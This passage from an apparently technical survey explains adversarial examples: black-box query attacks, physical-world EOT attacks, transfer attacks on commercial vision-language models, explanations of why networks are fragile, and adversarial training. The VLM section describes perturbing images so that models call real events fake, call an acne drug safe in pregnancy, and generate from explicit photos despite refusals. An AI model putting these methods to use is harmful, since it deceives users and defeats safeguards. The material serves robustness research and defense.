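1. The first random direction is (1, 0.5). The two queries return 0.215 and 0.185. Their difference, 0.030, divided by 2σ gives a slope of 1.5. Multiplying the direction by this slope gives (1.5, 0.75).
2. The second direction is (−0.5, 1.5). The queries return 0.175 and 0.225, so the slope is −2.5 and the product is (1.25, −3.75).
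3. The average of the two products is (1.375, −1.5).

The first direction alone would have given the wrong sign for the second value. The average has both signs right, and a PGD step under an ℓ∞ limit uses only the signs.

For small σ, the slope along u is the sum of each gradient component times the matching component of u. Multiplying this sum by component j of u gives terms containing the products uₖuⱼ. These products average to zero when k and j differ and to one when they are equal, so on average only the jth component of the gradient remains. Each estimate is very noisy because the attacker uses far fewer directions than there are input values, but some of the errors cancel out over many steps.

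### Searching at random

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random search instead of estimating a gradient. It starts by adding vertical stripes one pixel wide, with each color value shifted by +ε or −ε at random. At every step it picks a square at a random position, sets the change in each color channel to +ε or −ε throughout the square, and queries the model. It keeps the new square only if the correct class's lead over the strongest wrong class has shrunk. On a 224 × 224 image, the squares start about 50 pixels wide and shrink on a fixed schedule.

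Changing square blocks of pixels works well against convolutional networks, whose first layer applies filters to small square patches of the image. On a ResNet-50, the attack took 73 queries on average with squares, compared with 339 when it changed the same number of pixels at scattered positions.

The search can also compete with white-box attacks. On the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained, 50 runs of 20,000 queries each lowered accuracy to 88.25%, close to the best white-box result at the time, 88.13%. Under an ℓ2 limit of 2.5, PGD with 100 restarts left accuracy at 36.0%, while a single run of Square Attack lowered it to 2.4%. The network's gradients were misleading in that test, which did not affect Square Attack because it never uses gradients. Croce and Hein included it in AutoAttack for this reason.

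### When only the label is visible

A label alone gives the attacker no slope to follow. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, get around this by working backward. Their boundary attack starts from an image that already has a wrong label, such as random noise or a photograph from the target class, and moves it toward the original x. Each round has two parts:

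1. Take a random step sideways, keeping the distance to x the same, and check that the label is still wrong.
2. If it is, take a small step toward x and check again. Keep the new image only if it still has a wrong label.

The image therefore wanders along the decision boundary while getting closer to x. The attacker adjusts the size of the sideways steps so that about half of them succeed, the rate expected where the boundary is nearly flat. The search ends when even the smallest steps toward x fail.

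On a ResNet-50, the boundary attack's median squared perturbation was a third larger than DeepFool's and less than half that of the Carlini and Wagner attack at its default settings. Both of those other attacks use gradients. Brendel and colleagues also applied the boundary attack to Clarifai's models for recognizing brands and celebrities.

Ilyas and colleagues approached the same problem differently, by adding random noise to many copies of an image and measuring the share that receive the target label. This share changes gradually, so it can replace the missing probability in their gradient estimate. The method needs a very large number of queries. The table compares attacks on Inception v3 at ε = 0.05.

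| What the attacker sees | Attack | Goal | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All class probabilities | Square Attack | Any wrong label | 99.7% | 24 |
| All class probabilities | Random directions | A chosen label | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its probability | Random directions | A chosen label | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | Random directions with noisy copies | A chosen label | 90% | 2.7 million |

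At the time, Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that price, a targeted attack using full probabilities would cost about $22 per image, and one using only labels about $6,500. Withholding probabilities makes query attacks far more expensive, but it does nothing against an attacker who transfers images from a substitute model.

### One perturbation for many images

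All of these attacks compute a new perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation is a single δ that changes the model's label for most of the images it is added to, and the share of images whose label changes is its fooling rate. One way to look for such a δ is to maximize the average loss over a collection of N images:

maximize (1/N) · Σᵢ L(xᵢ + δ, yᵢ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The search for δ may be slow, but the attacker can then add δ to each new image without further queries. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed in 2016 that such perturbations exist. Liu and colleagues note that these perturbations also transferred between ImageNet networks, though this was tested only for untargeted attacks.

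A pattern can sometimes work on many images without being optimized. On VGG-16, another ImageNet network, Square Attack never failed at ε = 0.05, and its median number of queries was 1. Random stripes, chosen without any knowledge of the image or the network, therefore changed the label of at least half the images.

### Surviving a camera

Papernot and colleagues also altered a picture of a stop sign so that a network labeled it a yield sign, but they changed only the image file. An attacker who alters a real sign does not control the pixels that reach the classifier, because those depend on the distance, angle, light and camera. A perturbation that relies on exact pixel values may stop working when any of these changes.

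Expectation over transformation (EOT) includes this variation in the optimization. The attacker chooses a distribution T of transformations t, such as rotations, changes of scale and changes of brightness, and solves

maximize E_{t∼T}[ L(t(x + δ), y) ],

where E stands for the average over random draws of t. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. At each step the attacker can therefore draw a few dozen transformations, compute the gradient of the loss through each one, and move along their mean. This requires transformations that have useful derivatives. If t multiplies all the pixel values by 0.7 to imitate dim light, for example, the chain rule simply multiplies the gradient by 0.7. For a solid object, t is a rendering program that draws the object from a random viewpoint, and δ changes the colors on its surface.

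A high average lead for the wrong class doesn't guarantee that an attack succeeds from every viewpoint. Suppose that with one pattern the wrong class leads the correct one by 4 from one camera position and trails by 1 from three others, for an average lead of 0.25. With a second pattern it leads by 0.2 from all four positions. An attacker who maximizes the average lead would choose the first pattern, although it works from only one of the four positions. Researchers therefore need to test physical attacks from many viewpoints.

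Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, review attacks with printed photographs, eyeglass frames, stop signs, stickers and a 3D-printed turtle. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues made the turtle in 2017 with EOT, and an ImageNet classifier labeled it a rifle from most viewpoints. The adversarial patch, introduced by Brown and colleagues the same year, drops the requirement that the change be small. The attacker can print anything within one limited region and optimizes it to work across many positions, sizes and background scenes. People can see the patch but may take it for an ordinary sticker.

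Researchers disagree about whether such attacks matter for a moving vehicle. Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in 2017 that they mostly do not, because a car's camera captures a sign from many distances and angles as the car approaches, and a perturbation that works at one distance usually fails at others. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues responded to such objections with stickers optimized over varied views, which made a classifier misread a stop sign in most frames filmed from a moving car. Lu's group then pointed out that standard object detectors, which must locate a sign as well as classify it, still recognized the stickered signs. Later work used EOT to attack a detector directly.

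So the argument that changing viewpoints protect against attacks is weak when the attacker plans for them. The effect of a misread sign on a complete vehicle is less clear, since the vehicle may combine many frames and other information. Papernot and colleagues spoke only of danger to a car without failsafes. It is also unclear why an attacker would go to this trouble when they could simply cover the sign.

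### Deployed multimodal models

Vision-language models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions about images. Typically, an image encoder turns the image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and a language model uses the embedding to answer. The encoders of the best-known commercial models are secret, but attackers can download others, including several versions of CLIP, a model trained to give matching images and captions similar embeddings.

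The usual attack is a modern version of the ensemble method. The attacker picks a target image and solves

maximize Σᵢ cos( fᵢ(x + δ), fᵢ(x_target) ) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where the fᵢ are public encoders and the cosine measures how similar two embeddings are. They then send the result to the commercial model.

Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, attacked GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Llama 4 Maverick. They deliberately used nothing more advanced than PGD on several CLIP models, with ε = 8/255 in most tests. In one test, they perturbed eight photographs of well-documented historical events toward the text "fake news" and asked whether the events were real. Claude Opus 4.6 called them fake in 37.5% of trials, Qwen in 47.5%, GPT 5.4 and Llama in 67.5%, Grok in 97.5%, and a Gemini 3 image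 model in all of them.

They also perturbed photographs of ten celebrities toward one another, which gave 90 pairs. In 84% to 96% of cases, four models failed to name the person shown, but they named the intended person in only 22% to 54%. GPT and Claude decline to identify people, so the team left them out of this test. In a third test, image generators refused to make cartoons of ten explicit photographs. After the team perturbed the photographs toward pictures of dolls or teddy bears, the generators accepted 70% to 100% of the requests.

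Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not address this problem, because the model mistakes the picture for a different one and responds appropriately to that one. Zhang and colleagues argue that the attacks matter more now that people ask such models to check facts and compare products. They altered a photograph of Roaccutane, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, so that models would identify it as a prenatal supplement. Five of the six models said in all five trials that the product was safe to take during pregnancy.

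That attack needed ε = 32/255, however, because the models could read the name on the box. Printed text often made attacks harder. Long answers sometimes revealed what the model had mistaken the image for, and the perturbations were sometimes visible. The team also chose many of its images by hand, though a real attacker could do the same and test them privately first.

Later tests used larger sets of images and newer models. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) matched small regions of the image as well as its overall embedding. Like EOT, their method averages gradients over altered copies of the image, which in this case differ in exposure and color balance. In *Beyond Random Starts*, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained a network to produce a starting perturbation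 in a few passes, and an existing attack then improved it. With this start, 50 gradient steps worked slightly better than 300 steps from a random one. The table gives targeted success rates at ε = 16/255 on 1,000 pairs of images per model.

| Source | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | GPT-5.6, three versions | 55.7% to 61.4% |
| Jia and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% |
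| Jia and colleagues | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2% |
| Shahgir and colleagues | GPT-6.1 Sol | 36.8% |
| Shahgir and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5 | 72.1% |
| Shahgir and colleagues | Gemini 4 Argon | 50.7% |

The two teams used different attacks and different images, so the lower figures for the newer models don't show that those models are more robust. Shahgir and colleagues' rates fell to 17.3%, 49.6% and 36.1% on photographs from another collection, ObjectNet.

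Success rates also depend heavily on how success is defined. Both teams had the attacked model write captions for the perturbed image and the target image, asked a language model to rate their similarity from 0 to 1, and counted 0.5 or more as a success. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) also reports results with a threshold of 0.9, at which its best attack succeeded on only 3% to 15% of image pairs, depending on the model. So these attacks often make the model describe the main subject of the target image, but seldom the whole scene.

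Success also depends heavily on ε. When Shahgir and colleagues used three public encoders to attack six open models, their success rate was 69.0% at ε = 16/255 and 25.4% at 8/255. Zhang and colleagues did better at 8/255, but they ran 15,000 steps per image instead of 300 and often needed the model to get only one question wrong.

Simple image processing offers some protection. Jia and colleagues tested six methods on 100 pairs per model. The attack's average success rate against six commercial models fell from 85.5% to 80.3% with JPEG compression, which helped least, and to 58.7% with a learned method for cleaning images, which helped most. They did not adapt the attack to any of these defenses.

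## Why small perturbations change a network's output

An attacker can use small perturbations without knowing why they work, but a defender needs to know, because the cause determines what a defense can achieve. Better training should remove adversarial examples if they come from overfitting, but no defense can remove them entirely if they follow from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. Researchers have proposed both explanations and several others since 2013.

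Szegedy's team suggested the first explanation, that adversarial examples lie close to every input but are almost never found by chance, like the rational numbers among the reals. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that this leaves open the main question of why training would produce such a strange decision rule.

### Linearity and tilted boundaries

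Goodfellow and colleagues argued that linearity is enough to explain why small perturbations change a network's output. In any linear model with enough inputs, many tiny input changes can add up to a large change in the output. Networks aren't linear, but designers keep them close to linear because this makes them easier to train. For example, the most common nonlinearity, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), outputs either zero or its input unchanged. The main evidence for this explanation is the success of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

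Tanay and Griffin reply that the argument overlooks the original score, w·x, which grows as fast as the attacker's shift as the number of inputs increases. To test this, they enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear SVM on each version. Both had 2.7% error. Misclassifying 99% of the digits took an ℓ2 perturbation of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, which is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. The classifier was therefore no more sensitive with fifty times as many dimensions. Adding dimensions does widen the gap between the effect of a chosen perturbation and that of random noise of the same length, so high dimension explains why noise is harmless better than it explains why attacks succeed.

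Some linear classifiers have no adversarial examples. In another of Tanay and Griffin's tests, the left half of every image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM learned to ignore the left half. An attacker can change the SVM's label only by turning the right half past mid-gray, and a person would then also see the image as closer to the other class.

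Tanay and Griffin suggest that the decision boundary lies close to the data because it is tilted. Suppose the first of two input values is −1 for one class and 1 for the other, and the second always stays within 0.001 of zero. A classifier that uses only the first value has its boundary at a distance of 1 from every point. A classifier that adds 100 times the second value to the first also classifies every point correctly, since the extra term is never larger than 0.1. But its boundary is only about 0.01 away, and an attacker can cross it by moving the second value outside its range in the data. Images have many directions in which the data hardly vary, so a boundary can tilt a lot without reducing accuracy.

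Tanay and Griffin saw strong tilting as a symptom of overfitting and reduced it in linear SVMs with stronger regularization (penalties on large weights). In *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) conjecture that training on attacked inputs removes the tilt in deep networks.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026) prove a theorem in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that supports a form of the linear explanation for untrained networks. The theorem assumes that every weight is drawn independently from a normal distribution, as is common at the start of training. It also assumes a fixed number of layers, limits on how the layers' widths vary, and a smooth nonlinearity, which excludes the ReLU. For an input x with d values, most of them not close to zero, a single gradient step with an ℓ2 length on the order of ‖x‖/√d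 reverses the network's choice between two classes with probability at least 95%. For a 224 × 224 color image, √d is about 388, so the step is roughly 0.26% of the image's ℓ2 length, multiplied by a constant that depends on the architecture. This bound is essentially the best possible, because even a random linear classifier typically has its boundary at a distance of about ‖x‖/√d from x.

The proof combines three facts that hold with high probability:

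1. The network's output at x is at most some constant a in absolute value.
2. The gradient of the output at x has length at least C.
3. Within a distance of 2a/C from x, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

The gradient is therefore at least 2C/3 long throughout that region. An attacker who follows it for a distance of 2a/C changes the output by at least 4a/3, which is enough to push it past zero. The third fact is a version of the claim by Goodfellow's team that the network is nearly linear at the scale of the attack.

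But an untrained network's labels are arbitrary, so changing one is not an error in the usual sense, and training could make the network more or less sensitive. The theorem still shows that a network can be this sensitive without having learned anything from data.

### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that networks are sensitive to small changes because those changes carry real information. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to average zero. If the two classes have labels y = 1 and y = −1, the feature is useful when the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust when the average stays positive even after an attacker has chosen the worst perturbation for each input:

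E[ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y·f(x + δ) ] > 0.

Some features are predictive but fragile. For example, a faint texture might be common in pictures of cats but easy to erase. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor ears over such a texture.

To test whether such features exist in real images, the team trained a network on images whose labels look wrong:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
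2. For each training image, choose a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that sends each class to the next one on the list (every dog to "frog", for instance).
3. Use PGD to perturb the image until the network assigns it to the target class, with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. This is an average change of about 2 steps out of 255 per value.
4. Label the perturbed image with the target class.
5. Train a new network from scratch on only these images, and test it on ordinary, correctly labeled test images.

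To a person, the new training set looks mislabeled, with dogs labeled "frog", for example. If the perturbations only exploited quirks of the first network, the second network would learn nothing useful from them. The table gives the second network's accuracy on clean test images. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with nine broad groups of animals.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
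|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed target labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The result with fixed labels is more striking because the visible content is misleading. A network that learned from visible content to label dogs as frogs would call every clean dog a frog and score close to zero. The trained network reached 43.7%, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that also holds for unperturbed images.

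This is hard to reconcile with the view that adversarial examples are only a result of overfitting. It also suggests that they transfer between networks because networks trained on similar data learn similar fragile features. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the set with fixed labels, those that learned the most from it were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the original network.

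In a second experiment, they tried to remove the fragile features from the data. They started with a fairly robust network that had been trained on attacked inputs. For each training image, they picked another image at random and altered it until the robust network's last hidden layer responded to both images in the same way. They gave the altered image the training image's label, then trained a new network on the altered images in the ordinary way. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one.

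| Training method and images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at ε = 0.25 (ℓ2) | Accuracy at ε = 0.5 (ℓ2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Training on attacked inputs | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, images rebuilt with the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, images rebuilt with an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

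So ordinary training can produce a partly robust network with suitable training data, but it is much less robust than the network used to rebuild the images. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated this experiment under an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. Their robust network kept 61.6% accuracy, while the network trained on the rebuilt images kept only 2.0%. The researchers found that the second network still learned to use fragile features, apparently because it could recover them from the robust ones.

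### Replies to the relabeling experiment

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to test these claims. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that none of the attempted replications failed, although two of the researchers who ran them had been skeptical. Crawford's team later got 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with fixed ones. The disagreement is therefore about what the results mean.

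The perturbations might also contain faint traces of robust features. If an image of a dog has the random label "airplane", PGD may make it slightly bluer, and a new network could learn that airplanes tend to have blue backgrounds. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect by training a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. With random labels, the classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on clean test images, so part of the original accuracy probably came from these traces. With fixed labels, it reached 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. Goh concluded that fragile features plausibly account for most of the result in the fixed-label version.

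Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that a network can learn from wrongly labeled images even without the perturbations. He trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, and collected the 18,768 training images it misclassified. A new network trained only on these unmodified images, with the first network's wrong labels, reached 49.7% test accuracy. In another experiment, he had a digit classifier label pictures of clothing, and a new network trained on those pictures and labels recognized 91.04% of MNIST digits. Wallace's explanation is that the wrong labels carry information about the network that produced them, and the new network partly copies it.

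The original team replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that this is close to their own view. The first network can pass on only the features it uses. If the perturbations had exploited features that don't help with ordinary images, the copy would have done badly on the test set.

Perturbations of that useless kind do exist. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, changed PGD so that each step pushes the attacked network toward the target class while keeping ten other networks' predictions on the correct class. The attack still succeeded 98.6% of the time at ε = 8/255 under ℓ∞. A newly trained network assigned the target label to only 0.8% of these images, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. He then repeated the relabeling experiment with fixed labels. A network trained on his images classified 2.5% of clean test images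 correctly, and one trained on ordinary PGD images classified 23.7% correctly.

Nakkiran also built a data set that he thinks has no fragile features under any reasonable definition. Each image is all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the images have the wrong label. A linear classifier can resist ℓ∞ changes of 0.9 on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. But when a ResNet-18 was trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, ℓ∞ changes of 0.01 were enough to change its answer on almost every test image. The same network was robust after a single pass through the data, so overfitting is clearly the cause in this case.

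Ilyas's team accepted both results. They said they had claimed that fixing the bugs would not be enough, not that all adversarial examples come from features.

How common each kind is depends on ε. Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of a CIFAR-10 network from different random starting weights and checked whether each adversarial example also changed the copies' average output. They counted an example as a bug of the original network if it hardly changed that average. By their loosest threshold, 64.3% of successful attacks were bugs at ε = 1/255, 39.6% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. The bugs also tended to disappear when the image was changed slightly. After random flips, crops and small rotations, the attacked network gave the correct label to 85.7% of images made with Nakkiran's method, while 95.1% of ordinary PGD images kept the target label. A training method that favors flat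 regions of the loss made bugs much rarer but did not increase the perturbation needed to change features, which suggests that the two weaknesses are separate.

Researchers also dispute whether fragile features are as incomprehensible to people as Ilyas's team suggested. In *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and Lee (2022) averaged the perturbations that 270 ImageNet networks produced for noisy copies of the same picture. With the sign reversed, the average often looked like the object in the picture, because the attack had subtracted the object's visible features. Volunteers who saw only these patterns chose the right class out of 20 about 81% of the time. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) similarly suggests that fragile features respond to small patterns that normally occur as parts of larger, recognizable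 ones. If so, a feature's fragility depends more on how the network uses a pattern than on the pattern itself.

### Geometry in many dimensions

The geometric explanation is that every classifier makes some errors, and in a space with many dimensions, even a very small set of misclassified inputs can be close to nearly every input.

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) describes a network trained to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on. The spheres were in 500 dimensions and had radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones. Projected gradient descent (PGD) still found errors on the inner sphere, at an average distance of 0.18 from randomly chosen points. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

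Almost all the area of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, and this is true whichever direction one calls north. A random point on a unit sphere in n dimensions has a typical height of only about 1/√n above or below the equator. A cap around the north pole that covers 1% of the area must therefore reach almost down to the equator, and most points lie close to its edge. Gilmer and colleagues prove that a cap is the best case for the classifier, because any other set of errors with the same area is at least as close on average. If the classifier is right on a share p of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

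Φ⁻¹(p)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution falls. With n = 500 and 99% accuracy, this is 0.10. If the classifier makes only one error per million points, the distance rises to just 0.21. Most of the networks that the team trained came close to this limit.

The theorem does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors at all. Gilmer's team trained a network that squares its hidden values, a design well suited to spheres, and it learned a perfect boundary when it had unlimited data. With a million training points, it still made no errors on 20 million test points, but more than half of the 500 coefficients that describe its boundary were wrong, and it had adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) also describes a way to build a robust classifier for this data set.

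Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) extended this kind of argument to the unit cube, which contains all images with pixel values between 0 and 1, in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* They showed that most inputs have an adversarial example nearby in ℓ2 if each class is spread widely enough through the cube. Photographs may well not meet this condition, because nearly every point in the cube looks like static and real images occupy a tiny, highly structured part of it. For perturbations measured in ℓ∞, as in most experiments, the bound is uninformative when the number of dimensions is large.

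There are two good reasons to doubt that these theorems prove robust image classification impossible. First, a theorem about every possible classifier also covers people, who usually don't notice the perturbations that defeat a network, although they make some errors on attacked images. Second, as Ilyas and colleagues point out, researchers have trained reasonably robust networks on standard data sets, including some with proofs that no perturbation below a given size changes the output. Those proofs could not exist if geometry ruled out robustness at that size, though it could still impose a limit at larger sizes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, likewise concludes that this geometry probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

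### Too little data or too small a network

A robust classifier may exist but be hard to learn from the available data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a case where the extra data needed for robustness can be calculated. The two classes are normally distributed around opposite centers. Suppose each input has 10,000 values, the center of one class is 1 or −1 in each, and the noise in each value has a standard deviation of 5.

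A learner with a single training example can use it as the weight vector of a linear classifier. On new inputs, the score for the correct class averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of roughly 2,500, so the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time. But its weights are mostly noise, and an attacker can exploit all of them. Changing every input value by 0.5, a tenth of the noise level, shifts the score by about 20,000 and makes the classifier wrong on nearly every input. If the learner averages 25 examples, most of the noise in the weights cancels. The same attack then shifts the score by only about 5,800, and the classifier still labels almost every input correctly.

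When the noise grows suitably with the number of dimensions d, one example is enough for high clean accuracy, but robust accuracy under ℓ∞ requires on the order of √d examples. Schmidt's team proved that no learning method can do much better. Ilyas and colleagues think this follows naturally from their view, because a learner that must discard fragile features gets less information from each example. They add that a lack of data alone would not explain why a new network could learn anything from their relabeled images.

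*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a problem that more data cannot solve. In a version of its example, the first input value equals the label, 1 or −1, with probability 95%. Another 10,000 values each average 0.03 times the label, with noise of standard deviation 1. Each of these values predicts the label barely better than chance, but the sign of their average matches it 99.87% of the time. An attacker who shifts every value by 0.06 against the label reduces the accuracy of this average to 0.13%. A classifier that uses only the first value is 95% accurate with or without the attack. In this example, any classifier with 99% accuracy on unaltered inputs has at most 19% accuracy under attack.

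Whether real images contain such a conflict between accuracy and robustness is an empirical question. Ilyas and colleagues give a very similar example in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, though ordinary training doesn't find it. In practice, networks trained to be robust lose accuracy on unperturbed images, but the cause could be this conflict, a lack of data or imperfect training.

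A network may also be sensitive to small perturbations because it has too few parameters. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) study models with p parameters trained on n examples, each with d input values and a noisy label. They prove that, for broad classes of data and models, if a model fits the labels closely enough to fit some of the noise, its output must somewhere change at a rate of at least about √(nd/p) per unit of change in the input. About n parameters are enough to fit the labels, but fitting them smoothly takes about nd. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so nd is around 150 million. For a model with 1.5 million parameters, the rate is at least about 10, ignoring constants.

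A smooth fit therefore requires a large network, but training one may still produce a steep function. The result also depends on the network fitting noise, as happened with Nakkiran's black and white images.

### Which explanations fit together

Most of these explanations are compatible because they explain different things. Near-linearity explains how small changes add up once a network has certain weights, and fragile features explain why training produces some of those weights. A boundary that tilts in a direction where the data hardly vary uses a fragile feature if that direction predicts the label, and overfits if it doesn't. Either case implies a need for more data. The strongest version of each claim cannot be right: that all adversarial examples are bugs, that all of them are features, or that no classifier can resist perturbations of the sizes for which proofs of robustness exist.

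The explanations do make different predictions:

- If the perturbations are bugs, they should neither transfer nor teach a new network anything. For ordinary PGD at the usual limits this is false, and for Nakkiran's attack it is true.
- If lack of data were the whole problem, ordinary training on enough images should produce robust networks. Commercial vision-language models have learned from far more images than any CIFAR-10 network, and attackers still fool them at ε = 8/255. The feature account predicts this, since more data doesn't make a fragile feature less predictive.
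- If vulnerability came only from features in the data, untrained networks should not have it. Daniely and Mehalel's theorem shows that many do.
- If image classifiers were at a geometric limit like the one for spheres, the only way to make them more robust would be to reduce their errors on clean images. Training on attacked inputs does the reverse. In the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues it nearly doubled the clean error but made the network far more robust. Ordinary networks are therefore well short of any such limit.

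## Training on attacked inputs

The most direct way to make a network robust is adversarial training, which means attacking the network throughout training and teaching it the correct labels of the attacked inputs. Goodfellow's team tried this with FGSM in 2014, and Mądry and colleagues replaced FGSM with PGD in 2017. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, still calls adversarial training the most reliable known defense.

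### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as one optimization problem. If θ stands for the network's weights, the trainer solves

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where E is the average over the data. The inner problem is an attack: find the perturbation that gives the highest loss for the current weights. The outer problem is training: find weights for which even this highest loss is low. If the true worst-case loss were close to zero for some input, no permitted perturbation could change its label. But PGD may miss the true maximum, so a low training loss under PGD is not a proof of robustness.

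The effect is easiest to see in a linear classifier, where FGSM solves the inner problem exactly. In the earlier example, one input value matches the label 95% of the time, 10,000 others average 0.03 times the label, and ε = 0.06. A unit of weight on a weak value adds 0.03 to the correct score on average without an attack, but subtracts 0.03 under attack. A unit of weight on the strong value adds 0.90 without an attack and 0.84 under attack. Ordinary training therefore uses all the values, while adversarial training sets the weights on the weak ones to zero, which gives the robust classifier.

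### One training step

In a deep network the trainer has to run the attack again at every step, because perturbations that worked against the old weights may not work against the new ones. With common settings for CIFAR-10, a step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of images, for example 128, with their correct labels.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on each image, starting at a random point within ε = 8/255 and taking ten steps of 2/255.
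3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, and its gradient with respect to the weights.
4. Move the weights a little in the direction that lowers this loss. Then discard the attacked images and take the next batch.

Step 3 treats the perturbations as fixed, although changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions, because the gradient at the worst perturbation still gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Its assumptions don't quite hold here, since networks with ReLUs aren't smooth everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues nevertheless saw the loss under attack fall steadily during training.

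The main drawback is the amount of computation required. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, counted the operations in each training step. An ordinary step takes about as much computation as three forward passes through the network. Their adversarial version takes the equivalent of 27 forward passes, and the ten-step attack accounts for 21 of these.

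### The 2017 results and the need for larger networks

Mądry and colleagues trained two networks with PGD that kept about 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 89% on MNIST under attack (see the earlier table). Nobody had reported accuracy this high against such a broad set of attacks. With ordinary training, the same MNIST network had 99.2% accuracy on clean inputs, but FGSM alone reduced it to 6.4%.

They also found that robustness takes a larger network. They began with a tiny MNIST network, with two and four filters in its convolutional layers, and repeatedly doubled its size. Small networks could learn to classify clean digits, but after PGD training they gave every image the same label. Larger networks learned to resist the attack, and their training loss under attack kept falling as they grew.

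They suggest a geometric reason. An ordinary classifier only has to separate the training images, which are points, but a robust one has to separate boxes that extend ε in every direction around them. A simple boundary that runs between the points may cut through the boxes. Bubeck and Sellke's later theorem, that fitting data smoothly takes far more parameters than just fitting it, is consistent with this explanation.

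### Why training on FGSM alone fails

Attacking with FGSM would take much less computation, since it needs one gradient instead of ten. But training can lower the loss on FGSM's inputs either by making it low everywhere within the limit or by making it low only at the point FGSM produces. In the earlier example with a loss of 2δ − 20δ², a full step of 0.1 brings the loss back to where it started, although half a step would have raised it. A network with a loss of this shape resists FGSM but fails under PGD.

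Mądry and colleagues observed this failure at large ε, where their FGSM-trained networks had no robustness to PGD. At small ε, the loss is often close to linear within the limit. FGSM then finds nearly the same perturbations as PGD and is a reasonable attack to train on.

The failure can also appear suddenly partway through training, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. Pan trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small standard network, on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at ε = 8/255. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch (one pass through the training data), while the network remained robust to FGSM.

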